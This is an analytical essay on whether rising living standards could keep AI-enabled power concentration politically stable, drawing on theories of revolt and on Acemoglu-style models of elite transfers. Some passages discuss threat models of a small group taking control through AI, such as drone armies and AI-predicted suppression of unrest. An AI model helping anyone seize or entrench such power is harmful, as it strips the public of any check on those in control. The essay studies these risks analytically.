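# Can rising living standards keep AI-driven power concentration politically stable?

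## What the question is and why AI raises it

Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could make most people materially better off while a small group gains control over the economy, the state and AI itself. Heads of AI companies, economists and AI risk researchers have all described such futures. These futures raise the old political question of whether people will accept having less and less say if their lives keep getting more comfortable.

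Power becomes concentrated when economic, military or political control passes to a small group that others cannot check or remove. Political stability is the absence of events that threaten those in control. The term is neutral here, so a tyranny that nobody can threaten is stable. In a material bargain, people accept little political say in return for improving consumption. Scholars of autocracy often call this the authoritarian bargain, though it can exist without an autocrat. AI might allow a few people to offer everyone else such a bargain on very generous terms, but it is much less clear whether the bargain would last.

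### How AI could concentrate power

Governments need workers to tax, soldiers to fight and officials to carry out decisions, and all of these people can refuse. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argued that this dependence may do more than elections to keep states in line with what people want. A state that lives on its people's taxes gains by educating them and keeping them productive. If AI systems come to produce most of the output, the state's revenue will come from AI profits, and that reason for looking after the public will weaken. Kulveit and colleagues cite rentier states as a precedent. These states live mainly on income such as oil revenue rather than on taxing their people's work. Citizens who pay little tax take less part in politics, and rulers can use the oil money to buy the loyalty of the army and the leading families.

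Governments similarly depend on the population for force, because police and soldiers come from it. A government that treats people badly enough risks a mutiny or a refusal to shoot. Autonomous weapons would remove that risk. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, wrote that he fears one person or a handful could operate a drone army without anyone else's cooperation (*The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay of January 2026). Civil servants also limit governments, less visibly, by interpreting rules, delaying work and sometimes leaking information. Replacing them with obedient software would remove that limit.

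Large projects, including private ones, have also needed many people. *Extreme power concentration*, a profile by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, notes that the Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak and that Amazon takes 1.5 million to run. Anyone who wants to do something on that scale has to persuade that many people to take part, or at least pay them. A small group with a large AI workforce would not have to, and the group could be very small if companies kept their best systems to themselves.

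Power may also stay spread out. 80,000 Hours gives several reasons: competition could put equally good systems in many hands, the process by which AI speeds up its own development could stall, and voters, the press and existing institutions still have power and strong motives to defend it. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of the literature on gradual disempowerment, raises a different objection. It points out that accounts in that literature assume AI progress continues uninterrupted while people lose influence. If that assumption fails, unrest could slow concentration as well as result from it, because a country in turmoil may not keep building data centres on schedule.

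### The promise of abundance

Replacing people with machines could also make goods cheap. The price of almost anything includes the wages of the people who extracted the materials and made, moved and sold the product. If machines did that work around the clock at low cost, output would rise and prices would fall. Semafor's *Elon Musk wants to give everyone “universal high income”* explained Musk's forecast with this reasoning. In September 2026 Musk, the head of Tesla, predicted "effectively universal high income" and added that money might stop mattering: "if you want a castle, robots will build you a castle." Fore (2026), in *Elon Musk says money might ‘not even matter’ in the future*, reported the remarks and noted that Musk's own fortune had grown by some $300 billion that year.

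In an interview for Fortune's *How Demis Hassabis is leading Google through an innovator’s dilemma* (2026), Demis Hassabis, then head of Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, said he expected "a world of radical abundance" within 10 to 15 years if things are done right. Amodei thinks the economy might grow by 10–20% a year for a sustained period, which would double it every four to seven years. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes a possible future with enough material abundance to give everyone a life that today's billionaires would envy, but it also lists among the dangers a takeover by whichever humans control the most capable AI.

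These are forecasts, and some of the forecasters have a stake in them. Musk's pay package at Tesla includes a goal of delivering a million humanoid robots, and he has repeatedly postponed his predicted date for abundance. The effect on prices would also be uneven. Kulveit and colleagues warn that AI operations could compete with people for land, energy and raw materials, making some necessities more expensive while entertainment costs almost nothing. Machines also cannot multiply positional goods, such as the best building sites, whose value depends on others having less of them.

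Even if AI brings abundance, someone has to distribute it, and proponents disagree about how far abundance itself would solve that problem. Musk speaks as if output on such a scale would nearly settle the matter, with the government sending out cheques. Hassabis has called fair distribution "more of a political question", in remarks that PC Gamer quoted. In a July 2026 essay, which Reece (2026) excerpted on his blog, he was still asking what new economic models would let everyone thrive. Growth does not always reach the public quickly. The economist Stevenson, in *What Is There to Fear in a Post AGI World*, notes that in Britain between 1760 and 1840 output per head rose while real wages stagnated or barely grew. A typical person born as the new machines were spreading finished their working life before the machines brought them any gain.

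Amodei's doubt goes further, because it concerns the political process that Hassabis leaves the problem to. He writes that democracy is "ultimately backstopped" by the economy's need for the population as a whole. If people lose that leverage, the unwritten contract may lapse, and those in control may stop paying once nothing compels them to. Economists call this the commitment problem. In an interview reported by Fortune (2026), Amodei said he was "at least somewhat uncomfortable" with how much power was already gathering in AI companies, his own industry.

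Two fears in his essay rest on conflicting assumptions about the public's power. He warns the world's billionaires that if they oppose a well-designed tax on the new wealth, they will get a bad one "designed by a mob", and he foresees public anger and perhaps civil unrest. This assumes that the public can still influence those in power. He also fears a drone army that a handful of people could run, which assumes the public has lost that influence. Both fears could come true in sequence, with public anger having an effect at first and little effect later. It would then matter a great deal how long the first period lasted.

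### Twice as rich, with a fraction of the share

An absolute living standard is what a person can consume, regardless of what others have. Relative position is how a person's income, status or influence compares with that of others. For most of recent history, the two have moved together closely enough that people could talk about "doing well" without saying which they meant. AI could make them diverge widely, as a hypothetical society of two groups shows.

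| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public's income | 80 | 160 | doubles |
| Elite's income | 20 | 2,000 | rises a hundredfold |
| Total income | 100 | 2,160 | rises 21.6-fold |
| Public's share | 80% | about 7% | falls by more than nine-tenths |

By the absolute standard, the public has done well. If total income grew at Amodei's 20% a year, the change in the table would take about 17 years, and the public's income would grow about 4% a year. At 10%, it would take about 32 years, and the public's income would grow a little over 2% a year. For a rich country, those rates range from ordinary to very good, and a household looking only at its own budget might notice nothing strange.

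In relative terms, the same household belongs to a group that has lost most of its economic weight. The public could outspend the elite four to one at the start, but by the end the elite can outspend the public more than twelve to one. The elite can use that advantage to outbid the public for anything in fixed supply, including land, airtime and politicians' attention. Income is only one part of relative position, but with a gap this large it would be surprising if the elite did not also gain influence. Kulveit and colleagues call this outcome "relative disempowerment", in which people keep considerable purchasing power but lose their influence over economic decisions, and visible prosperity helps to hide the loss. They reserve "absolute disempowerment" for a worse case, in which people struggle to meet basic needs in a rich economy.

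Stevenson's evidence gives some support to those who think the doubling is what counts. Across countries, and between richer and poorer people within them, life satisfaction rises with the logarithm of income, so equal percentage gains in income go with roughly equal gains in satisfaction. She finds no income at which the effect clearly stops. Taken at face value, this relationship implies that the public in the table ends up more satisfied than it began, but that its satisfaction would have risen more than four times as much if it had kept its 80% share and received 1,728 units instead of 160. Stevenson adds the condition that all else stays equal, which it hasn't always done. Americans have grown less happy since the turn of the century, which she links partly to loneliness and partly to income gains going to the top. Life satisfaction is also only an indirect measure of what people will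 tolerate politically, since a satisfied person may still resent being governed by strangers.

Which of the two standards people use depends on their reference point, meaning what they compare their situation with. They may compare it with their own past, in which case 160 is very good, with the elite's situation, or with what they were led to expect. People who were promised far more might find a doubled income disappointing. Theories of revolt have long relied on such comparisons. Relative deprivation is the resentful judgement that one is worse off than some standard one feels entitled to. The J-curve is the claim that revolt is most likely when a long improvement gives way to a short, sharp reversal. The table gives only a start and an end, so it leaves out reversals along the way.

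### From discontent to loss of power

"Instability" can mean several things, which differ greatly in how much effort and risk they involve. Discontent is an attitude and requires only a private opinion. Hostile voting means voting against those in control or their allies, which requires little of voters but depends on elections whose results count. Protest, such as a march or strike, requires people to act together in public, usually at some risk. Revolt is an attempt to force those in control out, and people can die in it. Loss of power is the outcome those in control actually fear, and it can happen without a revolt, through an election or a palace coup.

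Discontent, protest and revolt need separate evidence, because people may be angry for decades without protesting, and a protest of a million people may leave the government in place. The steps between them depend on different things, and AI could affect each step separately. Discontented people start protesting when they can find one another and expect others to join them, which surveillance can prevent. Protest becomes dangerous to a ruler when soldiers hesitate to suppress it, but machines might not hesitate. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that a state with sufficiently advanced AI might predict unrest and shut it down before it exerted any pressure. Anger could then rise to record levels while the chance of revolt fell. Such a society would look unstable in opinion polls but stable in a count of revolutions.

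### Two kinds of quiet

That kind of calm can have two causes, which are hard to tell apart from outside. People may be satisfied, able to object but seeing too little reason to. Or they may be powerless, with plenty of reason to object but no effective way to do so. In both cases there are no protests in the streets, and even opinion polls may look alike, since people who fear the authorities have reason to tell an interviewer that all is well.

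If people are quiet because they are satisfied, stability should weaken when consumption stalls or when they start judging it by a harsher standard. If they are quiet because they are powerless, stability can survive a slump but should break down when the means of control falter or when people suddenly learn how many others share their view. In this second case, rising living standards may make people more comfortable without helping to keep the peace, since they could not revolt anyway.

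80,000 Hours expects powerlessness to be the stronger force at the extreme. If machines did all economic and military work, people would have no valuable labour to withhold and no force to threaten, so strikes and uprisings would lose their effect. Any material comfort would then depend on those in power choosing to allow it. The organisation also mentions an argument it doesn't find very persuasive, that rulers certain of keeping power would have less reason to censor or torture. If that were right, people might stay quiet because they were powerless, without the prisons and informers by which outsiders usually recognise this.

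Some cases fall between the two. In a hypothetical scenario from 80,000 Hours, the US economy triples by 2035 while executives of two AI companies gain control over what the government and the public can learn, and nearly everything people read suggests they have little to worry about. These people might sincerely say they are content, but whether that counts as satisfaction depends partly on what they would think if they were better informed.

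### What different kinds of evidence can show

Formal models of bargaining between rulers and the ruled can show what follows if both sides pursue their interests, including when a promise to keep paying is believable. Their conclusions are only as good as their assumptions about who can threaten whom. Experiments can establish cause, for instance whether learning one's rank makes a person angrier or less willing to cooperate, but they test attitudes and small stakes, which are far from revolt. Surveys can cover whole populations and follow them through booms and slumps. They are best at measuring discontent, but are least reliable where speaking freely is dangerous.

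Evidence about revolt and loss of power has to come from history. Statistics across many countries can show whether governments fall more often when incomes are low or when growth turns negative, but they can't easily show why. Histories of single countries can show the order of events, such as whether shortages came before the strikes, and whether the army was willing to shoot. That makes them the best evidence for whether people stayed quiet because they were satisfied or because they were powerless, but they cover only a handful of cases, and everyone interprets those cases knowing how they ended. All of this history comes from states that needed at least some people to work, fight and administer, though the oil monarchies come closest to an exception. Public reaction to AI since 2025 is evidence about the technology itself, but people still have jobs they can strike from and votes they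 can cast. Their reaction can show what they resent and how they vote on it, but very little about what they would do after losing both their jobs and their votes.

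## Theories of revolt in improving times

The economist Mancur Olson argued in *Rapid Economic Growth as a Destabilizing Force* (1963) that rapid growth destabilizes countries. He quoted several American officials who assumed, as most did after the Second World War, that prosperity makes countries calmer. Writers since the 1850s had noticed that revolts often come when life has been getting better, but they disagree about whether the danger comes when hardship begins to ease, when long gains reverse, when growth is fastest, or when people who have been left behind give up waiting. Some of these conditions could arise during an AI boom even if growth never slowed. Later critics doubted that discontent explains revolt at all. If they are right, rising living standards may matter much less for stability than they seem to.

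### When relief begins

Alexis de Tocqueville, in *The State of Society in France Before the Revolution of 1789*, found that France had been growing richer for decades before it revolted. The English traveller Arthur Young estimated that French seaborne trade had doubled in the twenty years to 1788. The government had also become gentler. The law still allowed tax officials to fine, imprison and flog people, but they used these powers less, and the king spent more on the poor.

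Discontent still grew, and the places that had improved most became the centres of the Revolution. Near Paris, personal forced labour had disappeared long before 1789, and officials assessed the main direct tax in front of the people who paid it. Old institutions had changed least in Brittany and around the mouth of the Loire, where people resisted the Revolution most fiercely.

Tocqueville attributes revolt in improving times to hope. People put up with an evil while it seems inevitable but find it intolerable once they can imagine escaping it. Removing one abuse also draws attention to those that remain. Tocqueville concluded that "the most dangerous moment for a bad government" usually comes when it starts to reform. On this view, unrest does not require a downturn and starts while burdens are getting lighter.

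He also gives a less famous, financial explanation. As the French state borrowed more and took on more public works, many more families came to depend on it for wages, contracts or interest. By 1789 it owed its creditors nearly 600 million francs, and it paid them as unreliably as it always had. Bad public finance, once a distant nuisance, now ruined private households. Merchants and investors, who normally support any government, became the most eager for change. A public that lived on payments from the state or a few AI companies would be exposed in the same way. A missed payment would hit nearly every household at once, and everyone would know who was responsible.

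The regional comparison is only suggestive, because Paris also differed from Brittany in having crowds, pamphlets and a nearby court. The harvest of 1788 was bad, and bread was very expensive by the following summer, so the Revolution fits a theory of sudden reversal about as well as a theory of reform. Researchers have since tested Tocqueville's idea more directly with an experiment in Pakistan.

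### When a long rise turns down

The J-curve, in which long gains end in a sudden reversal, comes from *Toward a Theory of Revolution* (1962) by the American political scientist James C. Davies. Davies argued that people come to expect steady improvement during good years, and that their expectations keep rising for a while after conditions worsen. A wide gap quickly opens between what they expect and what they have, and they fear losing everything they have gained.

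Suppose income starts at 100, grows by 6% a year for ten years, then falls by 5% a year for two years, while people continue to expect 6% growth.

| Year | Actual income | Expected income | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | none |
| 10 | 179 | 179 | none |
| 11 | 170 | 190 | 10% |
| 12 | 162 | 201 | 20% |

By year 12 these people are 62% richer than they were at the start, but about 20% below what they expected.

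By the same arithmetic, such a gap can open even if incomes don't fall. If income had stayed at 179, people would have been about a fifth short of their expectations after four years. If growth had slowed from 6% to 2%, they would have been that far short after six years, despite getting richer every year. When people are used to faster growth, a smaller setback is enough to produce the same gap. After a decade of 15% growth, a two-year standstill would leave them 24% short. These figures assume that expectations keep rising at the old rate. The gap would be much smaller if people adjusted quickly to bad news, and Davies had no surveys of how fast they adjust.

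Davies's three main cases were Dorr's Rebellion in Rhode Island in 1842, the Russian Revolution of 1917 and the Egyptian revolution of 1952. In Rhode Island, cotton mills had grown for decades and then slumped, while a colonial charter still denied the vote to men without land. Thomas Dorr's supporters wrote their own constitution and elected him governor, but their attempt to seize the state arsenal failed. In Russia, Davies saw improvement beginning with the freeing of the serfs in 1861, then a decline that ran from the repression after 1905 to the shortages of the First World War. Egypt had made gains since its formal independence in 1922, but after 1945 it suffered unemployment, defeat by Israel and a fall in the price of cotton.

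The cases fit the curve only loosely. Russia's "short" reversal lasted about a decade, and in Egypt a group of army officers took power. Davies also picked cases in which people had revolted, so his evidence can't show how many similar slumps passed without a revolt. Statistical tests across many countries are better suited to that. He later widened the idea of a downturn to include events such as a violent police crackdown on a demonstration, if they destroy people's belief that things will keep improving. This is plausible, but such an event precedes almost every outbreak, so the wider version is harder to disprove.

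Davies's theory also has to explain why disappointment becomes anger. The political scientist Ted Robert Gurr offered an explanation based on relative deprivation in *Why Men Rebel* (1970). In *Why Men Rebel Redux*, Gurr (2011) restates relative deprivation as a gap between what people feel entitled to and what they think they can get and keep. By this definition, people in the worked example who expected an income of 201 and received 162 would be disappointed, but they would have a grievance only if they believed they were owed 201.

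Gurr described three ways in which the gap can open:

- In *decremental deprivation*, people feel entitled to the same as before but can get less, as when a famine or a new tax hits a settled community.
- In *aspirational deprivation*, people can get the same as before but come to feel entitled to more.
- In *progressive deprivation*, both have been rising together until what people can get falls behind. The Dupuy Institute's *Why Men Rebel?* (2016) equates this pattern with the J-curve.

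An AI boom that fell short of its promoters' promises could produce something close to aspirational deprivation without any slump.

The breadth of the concept is also a weakness, since almost any discontent can count as some kind of deprivation. According to Johnston's *Revolution of Rising Expectations*, several studies of the American urban riots of the 1960s found the most intense rioting in cities where conditions for Black residents had improved most, as Tocqueville would have expected. But deprivation proved difficult to measure, and most research inferred people's feelings from economic statistics. When researchers asked people directly, they often found a weaker link between deprivation and unrest than the theory implied.

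### While growth is still fast

Olson thought rapid growth was itself destabilising. It moves people out of the families, villages, castes and trades that gave them a place in society. Some become poorer and resent it. Others become richer but find that the old elite still has the prestige and political office, so they want power to match their money. Olson expected rapid decline to destabilise a country too, because he thought instability came from the speed of change in either direction.

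Olson also argued that many people can become poorer in absolute terms during a boom. The American Interest's *Rapid Growth as a Destabilizing Force* (2006), an essay on his article, gives his reasons: investment takes resources away from current consumption, prices rise faster than wages, and the gains go to a few. Suppose five households each earn 20, and after some years of growth they earn 15, 15, 18, 25 and 60. Average income has risen by a third, which national statistics would show as a boom, but three of the five households are poorer, and the middle household's income has fallen by a tenth.

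If AI made most people better off, this part of Olson's argument would not apply, but the part about status still would. The political scientist Samuel Huntington condensed Olson's reasons into a list of nine, which *Economic Development and Sociopolitical Destabilization* (Korotayev, Vaskin and colleagues, 2018) reproduces. Several are specific to countries moving away from farming, such as migration to the cities and the spread of literacy. Others could recur in a rich country, such as some people gaining in absolute terms while falling behind others, and conflict between regions or ethnic groups over investment. Lawyers or programmers whose skills lost their value might keep a comfortable income and still feel that they had lost status.

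Olson's examples included Cuba before Castro, late tsarist Russia and interwar Czechoslovakia, which had the strongest economy in central Europe and the highest Communist vote in free elections. He weakened his case by also citing the rise in Czechoslovakia's Communist vote in the 1950s, when the government controlled the elections. The American Interest also cites West Germany and Japan after 1945, which stayed stable while growing very fast, and attributes this to the clear rules under which they grew. Olson himself thought it absurd to explain instability by growth alone.

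Huntington's own book, *Political Order in Changing Societies* (1968), explains why the same growth might unsettle one country and leave another calm. Cities, schools and mass media bring new groups into politics. If parties, courts and legislatures can absorb their demands, the country stays stable, but if these groups arrive faster than the institutions develop, their demands spill over into riots and coups. He summed this up in three ratios:

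- social mobilisation ÷ economic development = social frustration
- social frustration ÷ mobility opportunities = political participation
- political participation ÷ political institutionalisation = political instability

Social mobilisation here means the change in people's outlook and aspirations that comes with city life, schooling and the media. Political institutionalisation means the strength of a country's political organisations and procedures. The ratios make the argument easy to follow, though no one could actually calculate them. Huntington did give comfort a calming role, since in his account economic development lowers frustration. Mobility opportunities, such as the chance of a better job, give frustrated people something to do other than politics.

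AI could push these ratios in opposite directions. Higher consumption would reduce frustration, but the loss of careers would remove the usual route to advancement and leave politics as the main outlet. The danger would depend on whether institutions still gave people a real say, and power concentration weakens such institutions. Korotayev and colleagues note, though, that Olson and Huntington both expected the greatest unrest in middle-income countries and less in rich ones. An AI boom that began in rich countries with old institutions would therefore start with a relatively low risk of unrest.

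### When people stop waiting their turn

The economist Albert Hirschman, who had worked on development in the hopeful 1950s, wanted to know why countries that had accepted growing inequality later erupted in unrest over it. Hirschman and Rothschild (1973), in *The Changing Tolerance for Income Inequality in the Course of Economic Development*, compare the situation to a traffic jam in a two-lane tunnel. When the other lane starts moving, drivers in the stopped lane cheer up because they expect to move soon too. If only the other lane keeps moving, they suspect foul play, and some will eventually cross the double line illegally.

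The tunnel effect is the initial good mood people feel when others get ahead. They take others' success as encouraging news about their own prospects, and for a time this outweighs envy. In a 1961 survey in the favelas of Rio de Janeiro, nearly half of the residents said their situation had worsened over the previous five years, and three in ten said it was much the same. Most still said that industrial growth had benefited people like them, mainly citing jobs that friends, acquaintances or other Brazilians had found.

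Hirschman contrasts his theory with the J-curve because he thinks people can turn from hope to anger as time passes, even without a downturn. Rulers may get no warning, and the easy early years make them complacent. He applies this idea to a 1944 survey of American soldiers, which found that airmen were more frustrated about promotion than military policemen, although airmen were promoted far more often. Hirschman suspects that these quick promotions had raised the airmen's spirits in the early years of the war.

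Michael Rothschild's mathematical appendix shows how the reversal works. One group's income stays flat while another's grows at a steady rate *g*. The first group cares about its own future income, with a weight *γ*, and at first it expects to share in the other's gains. That hope fades at a rate *h*. The group may also feel envy, which is a negative weight *β*. After *t* years its contentment has changed by

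(*γe*^(−*ht*) + *β*) × *g* × *t*.

At first the hope in *γ* outweighs the envy in *β*, so contentment rises. Suppose that hope fades by about a tenth each year and that envy weighs a fifth as much as concern for the future. Contentment then peaks after about six years, returns to its starting level after sixteen, and keeps falling. The growth rate *g* changes how far contentment moves, but not the timing.

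In an AI boom the public's income would rise too. Once hope of catching up has gone, only two things affect a group's contentment in the model, its own income and its envy of the other group, and both depend on the logarithm of income. In the earlier hypothetical society, the public's income doubled while the elite's rose a hundredfold, and the logarithm of 100 is about 6.6 times that of 2. The public would therefore end up more content only if its own income, present and expected, weighed more than 6.6 times as heavily as its envy. People who barely compare themselves with billionaires would easily meet that condition, but people who often do might not.

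Hirschman also describes conditions that make the tunnel effect weak from the start. People must be able to imagine themselves in the winners' place, so the effect hardly works when the winners are foreigners or belong to a separate ethnic group. It works well when people attribute success to luck, since they may be lucky next, but badly when they attribute it to favouritism. He expected tolerance to decline as a few large firms came to control an economy, because those who missed out would blame the system. He adds in a footnote that a group that gets richer may also gain power, usually at other people's expense, and may use it to make others poorer. These conditions suggest that a boom run by a handful of AI companies would earn goodwill only briefly, if at all.

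Hirschman's theory explains many reversals after they happen, but it is hard to use for prediction. He admits that a country may find out how patient its people are only by developing. Gains to the public would also make that patience last longer, since people whose lives are improving slowly have less reason to revolt than people whose lives are not improving at all.

### Organisation, allies and the strength of the state

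In the 1970s a group of scholars argued that all such theories are wrong to start from grievance. Grievances are far more common than revolts, so grievance alone can't explain why people revolt in one year and not in another. Aya (1979), in *Theories of Revolution Reconsidered*, compares grievance to oxygen. Every fire needs oxygen, but changes in the oxygen content of the air don't explain when fires break out. Many people know they are badly treated but stay quiet because they lack the means to act or would be killed if they tried.

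The sociologist Charles Tilly, in *From Mobilization to Revolution* (1978), looked instead at how people organise, what resources they command and what opportunities they get, an approach close to resource mobilisation theory. For Tilly, a revolutionary situation is one of "multiple sovereignty", in which two or more groups claim to be the only legitimate government and part of the population obeys the challengers. It often begins with a split among those in power. Aya's example is Mexico in 1910, where wealthy liberals rebelled to stop the dictator's re-election and looked for allies among villagers defending their land against plantations. Together they started a war that killed between one and two million people, though neither group had set out to overturn the social order.

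In *States and Social Revolutions* (1979), the sociologist Theda Skocpol compared France, Russia and China, and traced their revolutions to governments that broke down under pressure from stronger foreign rivals while peasants were able to revolt. She doubted that relative deprivation could explain revolutions, since she saw it as widespread in every society. She argued that a government could lose nearly all its legitimacy and still be safe from popular revolt as long as its army and police held together.

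If Tilly and Skocpol are right, an AI-equipped state would be safe as long as it could fund itself and keep control of its weapons, however its people felt. A small elite could still quarrel, but this might not give the public a chance to revolt. Elite quarrels did so in Mexico because the liberals needed villagers to fight for them, whereas a rebel faction with its own machines would have little reason to seek human allies.

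Gurr accepts that most research confirms Tilly's claim that organisation is the immediate source of political action, and he regrets having treated violent protest as non-rational. But he points out that his 1970 model already weighed people's capacity to act against the government's capacity to repress them, and he faults Tilly for not examining how grievances help people to organise. Structure alone can't explain why young people in rich countries protested against globalisation, which had benefited them, when the poor of the global South did not. Their protests also count against the idea that material comfort is enough to keep people out of politics.

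Grievances can also weaken a state from inside, because soldiers and officials share them. An army holds together partly because its members think the government is worth defending. The two explanations are therefore harder to separate than the critics suggest, at least while humans do the fighting. Later work has brought them closer. The encyclopedia article *Relative Deprivation* describes how theorists such as Doug McAdam and Sidney Tarrow argue that political opportunities determine whether deprivation leads to rebellion.

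Whether concessions keep the peace remains disputed. Tocqueville thought reform was dangerous for a bad government, but Gurr says many studies have found that governments that respond with reform seldom face rebellion. Both could be right if reform usually calms people but is risky for a government that starts late and raises more hope than it can satisfy.

### Hidden discontent

Neither side explains well why revolutions surprise almost everyone, including the revolutionaries. In January 1917 Lenin told an audience in Zurich that his generation might not live to see the decisive battles, and the tsar fell within weeks. The economist Timur Kuran offered an explanation in *Sparks and Prairie Fires* (1989). People who dislike a government often pretend to support it, which he calls preference falsification. Each person weighs the discomfort of pretending against the danger of speaking out,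 which shrinks as more people do so.

For example, suppose ten people will each protest once a certain number of others are protesting, and their thresholds are 0, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9. The first person protests alone, because everyone else is waiting for at least two others. But if one of the people with a threshold of 2 has a bad week and becomes willing to join a single protester, there are now two protesters. That is enough for the next person to join, and so on until all ten are protesting, even though only one person's threshold changed. Nobody, including the police and the protesters themselves, could have predicted this, because nobody knew anyone else's threshold.

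The threshold theory helps explain why grievance is common but revolt is rare. In two equally discontented countries, protest may spread in one because each person who joins prompts another to join, but stall in the other because there is a gap between people's thresholds. Years of quiet are therefore weak evidence that a material bargain is working. Rising consumption may raise thresholds by giving people more to lose, but an outsider can't tell how close a country is to revolt. Because thresholds can't be observed until people act, the theory explains surprise revolts much better than it predicts them. It also assumes that enough people in the street can bring a government down.

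### Predictions for three kinds of growth

The theories have different implications for a boom that steadily raises everyone's living standards, one that stops, and one that leaves some people behind. Several entries in the table extend an argument to a case its author did not discuss.

| Theory | Steady growth | Growth that stops | Growth that passes some people by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tocqueville | Unrest if old burdens are easing and hopes run ahead of reform | Anger among those who depend on the state, if it fails to pay them | Unrest starts where conditions have improved most |
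| Davies | Quiet | Revolt likely if a sharp fall follows long gains; less so if incomes level off | Quiet, unless those left behind suffer a reversal of their own |
| Gurr | Quiet, unless people come to feel entitled to more than they get | Anger, as entitlement outruns what people can get | Anger if those left behind feel entitled to the same gains |
| Olson | Quiet if growth is slow, unrest if it is rapid | Unrest if the change is abrupt | Unrest among losers, and among winners who lack status |
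| Huntington | Quiet if institutions keep pace with new demands | More frustration, dangerous where institutions are weak | Frustration turns political where people see no other way up |
| Hirschman and Rothschild | Quiet | Worry spreads as people see others lose ground | Patience at first, then anger; anger at once if the winners seem a closed group |
| Tilly and Skocpol | Depends on organisation, allies and the state's strength | Dangerous mainly if the state runs short of money or its forces split | Dangerous if those left behind can organise and find allies |
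| Kuran | Quiet on the surface, whatever people privately think | A small shock may set off a sudden cascade, or nothing | Resentment may stay hidden for years and then surface suddenly |

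## Models of buying consent and what AI changes in them

The theories of revolt leave open how much a ruler would have to pay to keep the public quiet. Economists have studied this as a bargain between an elite that controls the state and a much larger public that might overthrow it. *A Theory of Political Transitions* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2000) sets out one of the best-known models. The elite is usually the rich, but Acemoglu and Robinson (2006) also count white people in apartheid South Africa and, for some periods, the army in Argentina. In an AI economy, the elite could be the owners of a few companies, or the officials who control those companies.

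### When revolt pays

Acemoglu's (2026) lecture slides, *Institutional Change, Democratization and Persistence*, give a simple version. The elite receives a share *θ* of total income *Y*. A revolt always succeeds, but it permanently destroys a fraction *μ* of the economy, and the public divides the rest.

- Without a revolt, the public receives (1 − *θ*)*Y* a year.
- After a revolt, it receives (1 − *μ*)*Y* a year.

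A revolt is worthwhile if the second amount is larger, which simplifies to *θ* > *μ*, meaning that the elite's share of income exceeds the fraction of the economy that a revolt would destroy.

Total income cancels out, so if everyone became ten times richer and the shares stayed the same, the public would have exactly as much reason to revolt as before. In the hypothetical society described earlier, the public's income doubled from 80 to 160 while the elite's share rose from 20% to about 93%. Suppose a revolt would destroy half the economy. At the start, rebels would be giving up 80 to get 50, so they would not revolt. By the end, they would be giving up 160 to get 1,080, so they would have a reason to revolt even though they were twice as rich.

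Real revolts often fail. To allow for this, suppose a revolt succeeds with probability *s* and that failed rebels are left with nothing. Revolt then pays only if

*s* > (1 − *θ*) / (1 − *μ*).

If the elite holds 93% of total income and a revolt would destroy half the economy, the public risks its 7% to win 50% of the original total. Revolt raises the public's expected income only if its chance of success is above 7/50, or 14%.

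That assumes people are indifferent to risk, which few are when their livelihood is at stake. If satisfaction instead rises with the logarithm of income, as Stevenson's evidence suggests, and failed rebels keep a tenth of what they had, they would need a 54% chance of success to justify revolting, compared with about 13% if they cared only about average income. Total income still makes no difference, because only proportional gains and losses count. But total income can matter if failure means death or a long prison sentence, since people with comfortable lives have more to lose. The simple condition therefore probably understates how much comfort discourages revolt.

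The model also treats the public as a single decision-maker. In practice, each person can stay home, let others take the risk and still benefit if the revolt succeeds, which the economist Gordon Tullock considered the main obstacle to revolution. The condition is therefore better understood as showing when the public as a whole would gain from a revolt than as predicting one.

### The price of quiet

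The elite can remove the incentive to revolt by transferring enough of its income to raise the public's income to what a revolt would be worth on average. In the same example, where the elite holds 93% of income and a revolt destroys half the economy, the transfer needed depends heavily on the revolt's chance of success. Amounts are percentages of total income and exclude the cost of collecting taxes.

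| Chance of success | Average value of revolt to the public | Transfer needed on top of the public's 7% |
|---|---|---|
| 14% | 7 | none |
| 30% | 15 | 8 |
| 50% | 25 | 18 |
| 100% | 50 | 43 |

Even if a revolt were certain to succeed, both sides would gain from a deal that avoided the destruction. The elite could pay 43 and keep 50, whereas it would lose everything in a revolt. On these figures, a rich elite should always be able to buy peace, and the difficulty is convincing the public that the payments will continue.

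### Why promises to keep paying may fail

People can't threaten revolt all the time. They may be able to organise during a war, a financial crisis or a split in the army, and then lose that ability when it ends. In Acemoglu's model, the public can threaten revolt in any given year with probability *q*. In other years the elite pays nothing, because it has no reason to. The public knows this, and compares a permanent gain from revolting now with transfers that will arrive only in years when it can threaten revolt.

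Suppose people value a payment next year at 95% of the same payment today, and threats arise in one year out of ten. If the elite pays only in threatened years, each payment must be about seven times as large as a steady yearly payment to be worth the same to them. With a 30% chance of success, the required transfers are as follows.

| How often the public can threaten revolt | Transfer needed in each threatened year, as % of total income |
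|---|---|
| Every year | 8 |
| One year in two | 15 |
| One year in ten | 55 |
| One year in fifty | 116 |

The elite can't provide the last figure, since it has only 93 to give. A public that rarely gets a chance to revolt has the strongest reason to use it, because it can't expect another one soon. This is the commitment problem, and it doesn't depend on the elite being short of money. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2024), which awards the economics prize, describes the same problem with promises of economic reform, which the elite has an incentive to break later.

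The table assumes that neither side remembers how the other behaved in earlier years. If the public does remember, it can punish a broken promise by revolting at the next opportunity, which may keep the elite paying in quiet years too. Acemoglu shows that this threat makes larger payments credible, but only up to a limit. Suppose revolt always succeeds when the public gets a chance, and the elite then loses everything. If such a chance comes in one year out of fifty on average, the elite would do better to keep paying up to 28% of its income than to stop and wait for the revolt. If it comes in one year out of five hundred, the limit falls below 4%. The public can therefore receive large, reliable payments even when chances to revolt are rare, but the payments shrink as those chances nearly disappear.

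When the public doesn't believe promises of future transfers, the elite can offer the vote instead. Elections give people a continuing say in taxes after the threat of revolt has passed. Acemoglu and Robinson use this to explain why European elites extended the vote in the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. But democracy costs the elite more than occasional transfers, and repression may cost less than either. In the model, elites allow democracy only at intermediate levels of inequality. When inequality is low, the public has little reason to revolt, and when it is very high, the elite would lose so much to taxation that it prefers to use force.

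An elite can also take the vote back. Argentina restored democracy in 1946, 1973 and 1983, and a coup followed each of the first two. Acemoglu and Robinson argue that elites are more tempted to stage coups in unequal democracies because voters there set higher taxes. By that reasoning, an AI boom that concentrated income could make democracies less secure even if nobody got poorer.

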